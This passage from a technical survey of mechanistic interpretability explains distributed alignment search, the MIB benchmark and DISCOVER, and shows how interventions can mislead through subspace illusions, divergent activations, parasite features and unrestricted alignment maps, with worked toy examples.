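The claim about neurons also does not extend to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be largely correct about neurons, but researchers would still need to search for directions in the stream.

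### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction or subspace that best fits a variable in a proposed algorithm. It trains an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. In DAS, this map is a rotation R. For a variable such as P, the researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates P should get, and then repeats these steps:

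1. Draw a base input and a source input, and run the network on both to get the activations h_b and h_s.
2. Rotate both, giving R h_b and R h_s.
3. Replace P's coordinates in the rotated base with those from the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back and finish the run on the base input with these new activations.
5. Run the algorithm on the base with P set to its value on the source, and compare its answer with the network's.
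6. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights alone.

Let D be a diagonal matrix with ones for P's coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and let y be the algorithm's answer from step 5. The new activations and the loss are

h* = Rᵀ[(I − D) R h_b + D R h_s]

loss(R) = −average of log p(y | base, do(h := h*))

The average is over many pairs of inputs, and R must remain a rotation (more exactly, an orthogonal matrix, with RᵀR = I). Measuring IIA on new pairs then shows whether the result generalises.

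A network with two neurons is enough to show why the rotation matters. Let P and Q be 1 for a matching pair and 0 otherwise, and suppose a trained network stores them as

h₁ = 0.8P − 0.6Q, h₂ = 0.6P + 0.8Q

Later layers compute u = 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂, which equals P − Q, and answer yes with probability σ(5 − 10|u|), where σ is the logistic function. The network therefore almost always answers yes when P = Q and no otherwise.

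Take a base with P = 1 and Q = 0, where the activations are (0.8, 0.6), and a source with P = 0 and Q = 1, where they are (−0.6, 0.8). Setting P to 0 in the base makes P and Q equal, so the pairwise algorithm predicts yes. The last column covers all 16 combinations of base and source values:

| What the experimenter swaps | New activations | u | Probability of yes | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (−0.6, 0.6) | −0.96 | 1% | 50% |
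| h₂ | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1% | 50% |
| both neurons | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 1% | 50% |
| the axis 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 99% | 100% |

No choice of neurons does better than chance, but the rotated axis is right every time. In the rotated coordinates the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 0), which rotating back leaves unchanged.

DAS could find this axis by starting from h₁ and rotating. The loss on this trial is 4.6 at 0 degrees, 1.0 at 20 degrees and below 0.01 at 37 degrees, where the axis lines up with P. Swapping Q's axis would also produce a yes here, so a single trial is not enough to identify P, but other pairs distinguish P from Q.

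### Early results with DAS

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023 and tested it on small networks trained on the hierarchical equality task. It found subspaces for the two equality variables with perfect or nearly perfect IIA, while a search over sets of neurons did much worse. They had similar success with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which they compared with an algorithm that has a variable for negation.

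Later that year, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, such as $2.00 to $5.00 and $3.50, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Of the four algorithms they compared, the two that fitted Alpaca well check the amount against the bounds, one with a variable for the lower bound only and the other with a variable for each bound. An algorithm that measures the distance from the middle of the range fitted much worse, although it gives the same answers. The alignment also held when the researchers changed the instructions or added irrelevant text.

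Boundless DAS learns how many coordinates to swap, which the original method leaves to the researcher. Someone must still propose the algorithms. Because DAS trains R to make the interventions succeed, they can succeed through a pathway that the network does not normally use. The next section discusses this problem.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

Papers test their methods on different models and tasks, so their scores are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which a group including Mueller and Geiger published in 2025, tests every method on the same set of tasks and models. The tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

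In the circuit track, a method ranks the edges of the network, and the benchmark keeps different shares k of them. Let m(C) be the task performance of a circuit C, m(N) that of the full network, and m(∅) that of the network with every edge ablated. The score at each size is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

MIB summarises the scores over all sizes in two ways. The first is the area under f as k goes from 0 to 1, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The second is the area between f and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full network. A circuit that outperforms the network improves the first score and worsens the second, so MIB separates good performance from similarity to the network, while a single faithfulness percentage mixes them.

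In the variable track, a method has to find the features in a layer that hold a given variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The score is IIA on new pairs of inputs.

When the benchmark was published, gradient-based attribution (including EAP-IG) and methods that train a mask over the edges did best on circuits. DAS did best on variables, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The SAE result is more surprising, since the benchmark also used interventions to select which SAE features to swap. It suggests that easily interpreted features are not necessarily good places to intervene on a particular variable.

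### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

DAS often produces an IIA that is well above chance but far from perfect. This could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
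2. Find a candidate location for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, and connect two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted result in both directions. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a connection.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and see which properties it relies on.

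They demonstrated the method on GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each o is a comparison between two tokens and is true half the time. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one early location, DAS matched this variable with an IIA of about 0.78.

The graph split the inputs by whether o₁ AND o₂ was true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a location that holds only o₃ looks as if it holds the whole answer. If the location holds only o₃, swaps within either group always succeed, while swaps between groups succeed half the time. With random inputs, 62.5% of pairs fall within a group, so the expected IIA is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.81. The measured value is close to this, which supports the reading that the location holds only o₃.

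Li and colleagues then added o₁ AND o₂ to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to o₁. They thus recovered the structure of the formula from a hypothesis that initially contained only the output. They also applied the diagnosis to tasks on factual recall and tracking which objects belong together.

High agreement within a group is good evidence for an abstraction only if the variable and the predicted answer both vary within that group. In the group where o₁ AND o₂ is true, for example, the answer is always yes, so even a swap that has no effect would count as a success.

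### Structured representations and DISCOVER

The simple form of the linear representation hypothesis cannot account for word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts, so their vectors would have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks bind each item, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. They write a representation as

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

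where f ⊗ r is the table of all products between the entries of a filler vector and those of a role vector, and W and b turn the summed table into an activation vector.

For example, let "cats" be 2, "dogs" 5, the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1) = (2, 5), and the reversed sentence becomes (5, 2). Adding 2 and 5 without the roles would give 7 for both sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis and derives a range of existing interpretability methods from it.

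McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, trains the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to reconstruct a network's activations, then substitutes the reconstructions for the real activations. With this substitution, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b kept almost all of its accuracy on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points.

The formula also predicts how to edit part of a representation. Subtracting the old filler–role term and adding the new one changes a filler. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Changing a role should make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended output 90.3% of the time on average.

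These edits test the hypothesis in a way that DAS does not, because DAS trains directly for successful interventions. DISCOVER trains only to match activations, so nothing in its training forces the edits to work. McCoy and colleagues also withheld some combinations during training, such as the letter C in third position, and found that DISCOVER could still represent them. It could not have done this reliably if the network stored every combination as a separate concept.

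The results are weaker evidence about where the computation happens, because each edit can change the activations at many tokens and layers. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word in question, changing the filler still worked almost as well, but changing the role worked much less often. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses the structured information, but not which steps turn it into an answer. The researchers also had to supply the roles. They compared five schemes, and the best used roles designed for each task.

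### Whether the choice of variables is subjective

Some critics argue that this kind of choice comes before causal inference and that no causal method can justify it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point about medicine in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). The question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how weight would change, because exercise, surgery and illness can all reduce weight but affect survival differently. Similarly, whether an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful, so two researchers with different definitions can run the same intervention and disagree about what it showed.

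An SAE learns the variables from data, but someone must first pick the training data, the layer and the sparsity penalty. People usually judge the result by whether the features look sensible. DAS likewise depends on the decision to allow only rotations.

Another reply is that an intervention on a network's activations is completely specified, so the ambiguity lies only in the label. Critics accept this but point out that a precise intervention can still be labelled incorrectly. They recommend defining each concept in plain language, having people check a sample of cases, and publishing the labelling procedure with the code. A language model can apply the definition to many cases, and others can then dispute or refine it.

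The objection is strongest against the idea that a formal method could find the right variables without human judgement, but it does not show that all choices of variables are equally good. The distance-from-the-middle algorithm was a reasonable guess about Alpaca, and interventions gave evidence against it. Li and colleagues' failed swaps gave evidence of a variable missing from their hypothesis, although they could recognise it as o₁ AND o₂ partly because they had already decided to describe the inputs in terms of o₁, o₂ and o₃.

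## Interventions that produce misleading successes

An intervention can change the network's output in the way a hypothesized algorithm predicts, but through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary inputs. DAS is especially likely to find such pathways because it searches for a subspace by training on whether interventions there produce the predicted outputs.

### The subspace illusion

To patch along a direction v of length 1, an experimenter takes the base activation h_b and the source activation h_s and computes

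h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · v) v

Here v has two roles. The dot product measures how far the two activations differ along v, and the final v sets the direction in which that difference is added. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that different components of v can fill these two roles. Suppose one direction varies with the input but affects nothing downstream, and a second direction could change the output but is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every input. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them takes the difference along the first direction and adds half of it along the second.

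Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ has no outgoing connection and h₂ is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source:

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
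| the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal patch works as well as patching h₃, even though replacing both of its units completely has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In this task, the name movers read a position signal from the S-inhibition heads. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

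| What the experimenter patches | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| the direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. The last row shows the result for the residual stream when only the part that the name movers' queries read is kept, and the effect hardly changed.

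The MLP result held on test sentences with new names and templates, so overfitting does not explain it. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the patch does not require the MLP to have learned anything about the task. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two communicating components, because the MLP's neurons vary with whatever signal passes through the residual stream and its output matrix can write in nearly any direction.

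They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL when they patched facts, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. They also showed that these patches are nearly equivalent to a popular fact-editing method that makes a small change to one layer's weights. This could explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

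In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, agree that the MLP pattern will be common but consider it a fact about the geometry of activations. Activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation can lie partly in those directions. Removing that part may then weaken the effect of a valid patch.

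Wu and colleagues use the toy network to show that this test makes even the correct direction look like an illusion. The part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

However, the 20% comes from the vector's length. The patching formula uses v twice, so a vector of length 0.45 shrinks the effect to a fifth. Patching along the same direction with a vector of length 1, as the formula requires, gives an output of 5, the full effect. The test still can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading diagonal if all three units count as one layer, because the readable part of the diagonal points in the same direction and gives the same result. The test works if h₁ and h₂ form an MLP and h₃ is the residual stream that bypasses it. The readable part of the diagonal is then h₂, which has no effect, while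 h₃ keeps its full effect.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the boundaries between components matter. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, after a suitable rotation of the toy network's hidden layer, the misleading direction plays the role of h₃. They still defend the boundaries because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit measure can be large even when the output barely changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the position signal, so one that removes half of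 the logit difference is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. The low flip rate shows that this direction does not control the answer, but it doesn't explain why one direction has a large effect when replacing the whole MLP has almost none.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. A direction found this way only has to match the algorithm "return the source's answer", which does not describe how the model stores facts.

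Makelov and colleagues also discuss another way to describe the illusion. In the toy network, patching along the perpendicular diagonal (h₁ minus h₂) lowers the output by 4, from 1 to −3. One could therefore say that the two units contain two real signals, +4 and −4, that always cancel. Under either description, patching both units in full has zero effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation less plausible because random weights produce it too, and because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP along the route.

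Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalised this observation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so it favours such parts. On a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction that DAS found in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the whole state's effect brought the effect of patching the direction close to that of patching the whole state.

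By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in the IOI experiment is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for that direction, including that the S-inhibition heads write to it. A larger effect than the whole state's is therefore a sign that training exaggerated the direction's effect, but the direction may still be real.

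### Activations that no input produces

The diagonal patch in the toy network sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is zero on every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations divergent and shows that they are hard to avoid.

Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disk with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is

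c + (u₁, v₂)

which lies outside the disk whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². For example, let r be 1, u be (1, 0) and v be (0, 1). The patched activation is then c + (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex sets that stay closed under all such swaps are boxes whose sides line up with the axes.

This guarantees that some swaps leave the set, but not that most do. For points spread evenly over a disk, only about 9.5% of swaps land outside the disk. Real activations have far more dimensions and less regular shapes, so Grant and colleagues measured the problem directly in language models. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations further from natural ones than natural samples were from each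 other.

Divergence can be harmless. Patching h₃ in the toy network is the correct intervention, but it produces (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are equal on every real input. The mismatch has no effect because nothing downstream uses h₁. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only a variable's sign. Suppose they use only the sign of b, and a and b are both 1 on some inputs and both 3 on others. Swapping b can produce the new combination a = 3, b = 1, but the network behaves as before because b is still positive.

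Divergence is harmful when it switches on a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, four activations feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation:

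| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works entirely through u₃, which no natural input activates, so it gives no evidence of how the network recognises A.

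The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends on u₃ and a context signal. The answer changes to C when the context signal exceeds 1.25 for natural activations, but at 0.75 for the first shifted activation. An experimenter who tested only context signals below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

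The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose adds a term to the DAS loss. For each intervention, they collect natural activations in which every variable already has the value it should have after the swap, and average them to get a target h_CL. With ĥ as the patched activation, the added term is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

which is smallest when the patched activation matches the target in both position and direction. On Alpaca's price-range task, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without reducing IIA.

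They also trained alignment maps on a synthetic task using only a version of the new term. Divergence, measured as the distance between the natural and patched distributions, fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. This IIA is better evidence than usual because the training did not reward the correct output. The new maps also worked better on classes they had not seen in training. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes, although the runs also differed in which loss they used.

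The method needs natural inputs with the right combination of values, and someone has to label them according to the proposed algorithm. Activations closer to natural ones may still switch on a silent pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, partly because the distinction depends on what the experimenter is claiming.

### Parasite features

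Even a completely natural patched activation can give a misleading result. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies alignment maps that connect two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. Unlike the dormant direction in the subspace illusion, the steering direction may be one the network uses all the time.

The paper's example starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and let n be the value along the direction that controls the verb, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (g, n) = (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1,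 −1). Both should continue with "is".

A researcher might falsely claim that gender controls the verb, with "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. To support this claim, they could re-express the activations in the coordinates g and n − g. This change of coordinates is linear and invertible, so it loses no information.

1. In the new coordinates, "man" is (−1, 0) and "woman" is (1, −2).
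2. Replace the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman", which gives (1, 0).
3. Convert back. Since g is 1 and n − g is 0, n must be 1.

Changing the gender while keeping n − g fixed also changed the number, so the model now outputs "are". The patched state (1, 1) is also the state that "The women next to the counter" would produce, so a test for unnatural activations would not flag it.

A rotation has less freedom because it reads and writes along the same direction. In this example, the best direction is the diagonal between g and n, and patching along it adds half of the gender difference to n. The patched state is (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". If the gender neuron ranged from −3 to 3, the same rotation would produce (0, 2), and the model would output "are".

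Sutter and colleagues prove both cases in general. A suitable linear map exists if the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart, relative to how close natural activations come to the steering threshold. For rotations, the distance between the groups must exceed a minimum set by the full range of natural activations along the steering direction. The problem becomes much worse when the map is unrestricted, as the next section explains.

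### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

To test this on real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than DAS. These maps apply the usual rotation and then mix two of the coordinates with an invertible linear map, and the experimenter swaps one of the two. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. On new sentences, the maps changed the verb more strongly than rotations did.

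The new maps' advantage over rotations varied between models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the new maps shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold, and rotations shifted them 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map shifted the odds about 12-fold, so restricting the search to rotations gave no protection there.

This false claim would not mislead anyone for long, since the model doesn't produce "The woman are" without an intervention. The second experiment is more worrying because it tests a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a carry variable for two-digit addition, which is true when the last digits add up to 10 or more. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second should change the model's answer from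 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solves over 99% of such sums, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The more flexible maps found one that controlled the answer well, most successfully at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then ran three tests to find out whether the model really used it:

- **Moving activations around the plane.** The map's two coordinates form a plane, and the researchers moved activations to points all over it. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real agreement between subjects and verbs in Pythia, each group of inputs was already in the region that produced its own verb.
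- **Deleting the plane.** Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. With random digits, 45% of sums need a carry, so losing the only copy of this variable should do far more damage.
- **Changing what the carry does.** They retrained the map so that the same carry variable would change the answer by n instead of 10. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every n from 1 to 9.

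The third test is the most convincing. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so a method that can find a variable that does this provides little evidence that the model has the usual carry variable when it finds one. The deletion test is weaker because other parts of the model might compensate for the deletion, and the drop was slightly larger than for random planes. None of the tests rules out a carry variable in Llama, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could be non-linear.

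The theory's main weakness is that it lacks an exact definition of "unrelated" directions. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they think are usually sufficient: the directions represent unrelated concepts in the training data, or moving along one does not affect where the other changes the output. The first condition is easy to apply to gender and verb number in English, but much harder to apply to a task that nobody yet understands.

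### Recommended checks

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for variables at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal at that position can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking which earlier components write to a direction and which later ones read it. Removing the part of a direction that later layers don't read detects the illusion in the MLP, but it can miss a parasite feature, because the model may use its gender direction for something else, such as choosing pronouns.

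Wu and colleagues ask for many training examples, separate test examples, and an algorithm that predicts more than the source's own answer. These precautions guard against overfitting, but they would not have detected the false carry variable, which passed on 1,000 new test pairs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole state alongside the effect of replacing any learned part of it. This comparison would reveal the problem in the gender example, where replacing the whole state of "man" with that of "woman" still gives "is". The comparison is less useful for the carry variable, because the predicted answer, 81, is not the answer to either sum.

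Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that could affect later layers and repeating interventions in different contexts. In ReLU networks, researchers can also look for units that become active only after the patch.

Sutter and colleagues see good reasons to try more flexible maps when rotations fail, if researchers then test whether the result is parasitic. Their test with other values of n is easy to adapt. Researchers can keep the same input variable, give it an effect on the output that the network almost certainly does not implement, and train the same kind of map again.

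## When different explanations pass the same tests

The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama passed the same test that a real carry variable would pass. Even when every intervention works as intended, several explanations can fit the evidence equally well.

### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

Joshi and colleagues borrow three terms from causal inference to say how far a set of results narrows down the answer.

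An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the research question. In a study of refusal, it could be the refusal rate after a researcher replaces one layer's activations h with h′, written p(refusal | do(h := h′)).

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Someone who can only look at an iron filing and weigh it cannot tell whether it is magnetised, so "magnetised" and "not magnetised" belong to the same class until that person can also test the filing with a magnet.

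An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence give it the same value. The two networks that add three digits, one of which has idle units, give the same outputs and the same probe results. But when the first hidden unit is set to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), one network outputs 12 and the other outputs 6, so the original outputs and probe results cannot identify the output under this intervention. Running the intervention does identify it, but a result of 12 does not identify the network, because many other networks would also output 12.

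### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1.

They first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right output. For each of these, they then listed the ways of assigning logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

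They also worked from the algorithm to the network. XOR has many formulas, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

and there are 56 with at most three levels of gates. Méloux and colleagues took just two formulas and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, and each formula had at least one.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

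These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both can be right if the network computes a result in one layer and copies it to the next. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, so a neuron's activations do little to narrow down what it computes. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit networks that perform more tasks.

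The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. So if the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Two inputs that always agree

More data helps only if it varies in the right way. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. In a minimal version, x₁ determines a hidden variable A, which determines the output, and nothing depends on x₂.

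Suppose a simpler model is a chain of one input, one hidden variable and one output, with its input matched to x₂. It fits every ordinary run, because x₂ always equals x₁. It also fits every intervention on A, because A alone then determines the output in both models. The simpler model therefore passes as an abstraction even though its input is matched to the wrong variable, and its predictions fail when x₁ and x₂ differ.

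One commenter replied that every explanation faces this risk, because for any finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that agrees with the first on all of them but differs on another. The post's author accepted this but objected instead that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even where its predictions are right. Another commenter suggested adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation. The author answered that this would guarantee correct predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

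The puzzle arises only if the experimenter cannot use unequal inputs. Otherwise, they can change x₂ alone and see that nothing happens. Changing one thing alone is easy with two numbers, but it can be hard with properties of text. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of sparse autoencoder that provably recovers concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some of those concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate the two.

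### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, every variable had to be located in particular neurons. Alignment maps remove this limit. DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the maps can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

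A tiny network shows how the proof works. It reads two bits, a and b, copies them into two hidden units, and answers yes if the units differ by less than 0.5, so it answers yes when a = b. Consider two algorithms that both store V = a. One compares V with b. The other ignores V and works out the answer directly from the input. Swapping the first hidden unit would rule out the second algorithm, but a suitable map can rescue it:

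1. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and give their activations the new coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for V and the second is a spare. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input by itself.
2. Swap V by combining the source's first coordinate with the base's second. With 00 as the base and 10 as the source, this gives (3, 1), which no input produces.
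3. Work out what the algorithm outputs after this swap, which is possible because the two numbers identify both inputs. Then choose unused activations for which the network gives that output, and let the map translate (3, 1) into them.
4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs of coordinates.

Each algorithm gets its own map:

| Algorithm | Its output for base 00 with V from 10 | Activations assigned to (3, 1) | Network's answer |
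|---|---|---|---|
| Compares V with b | no | (7, 9) | no |
| Ignores V | yes | (7, 7) | yes |

Both algorithms now have an IIA of 100% on the same network. The map has become a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only reads them out.

Sutter and colleagues apply this construction to each layer in turn. If the inputs are countable, so are all the activations and swaps they produce. Uncountably many activation vectors produce each possible answer, so there are always unused ones for the map to use.

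### How realistic the assumptions are

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | true of text and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers |
| No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer | proved for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic, but ReLU units can break it |
| At every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer | a large vocabulary can leave words that a model can never rank first, though this seems rare |
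| Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer | easy to meet with a small algorithm and a large network |
| The network gives the right answer on every input | roughly true of many models that researchers choose to study |

The second assumption matters most, because the lookup table works only if the input can be identified. The handmade equality network from earlier violates this assumption, because its first layer loses the value of x₁ whenever the first pair matches, and no map can recover that value.

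Sutter and colleagues checked the assumption on a network trained for the equality task, with vectors of four numbers in place of digits. They found no two of 1,280,000 inputs with the same activations, and the result held in ten repetitions. But training had pushed some activations very close together. In the third layer, the closest pair they found was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.085 for the inputs themselves. The smallest distance between pairs that needed different answers averaged about 0.09 across the repetitions. The layer therefore still distinguishes inputs that need the same answer, but a map has to detect extremely small differences to use this information.

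The fifth assumption matters less than it seems to. The network must give the right answer by itself when the base and the source are the same input. But most other swaps create a state that no input produces, and the map can then be defined to produce activations that lead to the right answer.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which they could make more complex by adding layers or widening them.

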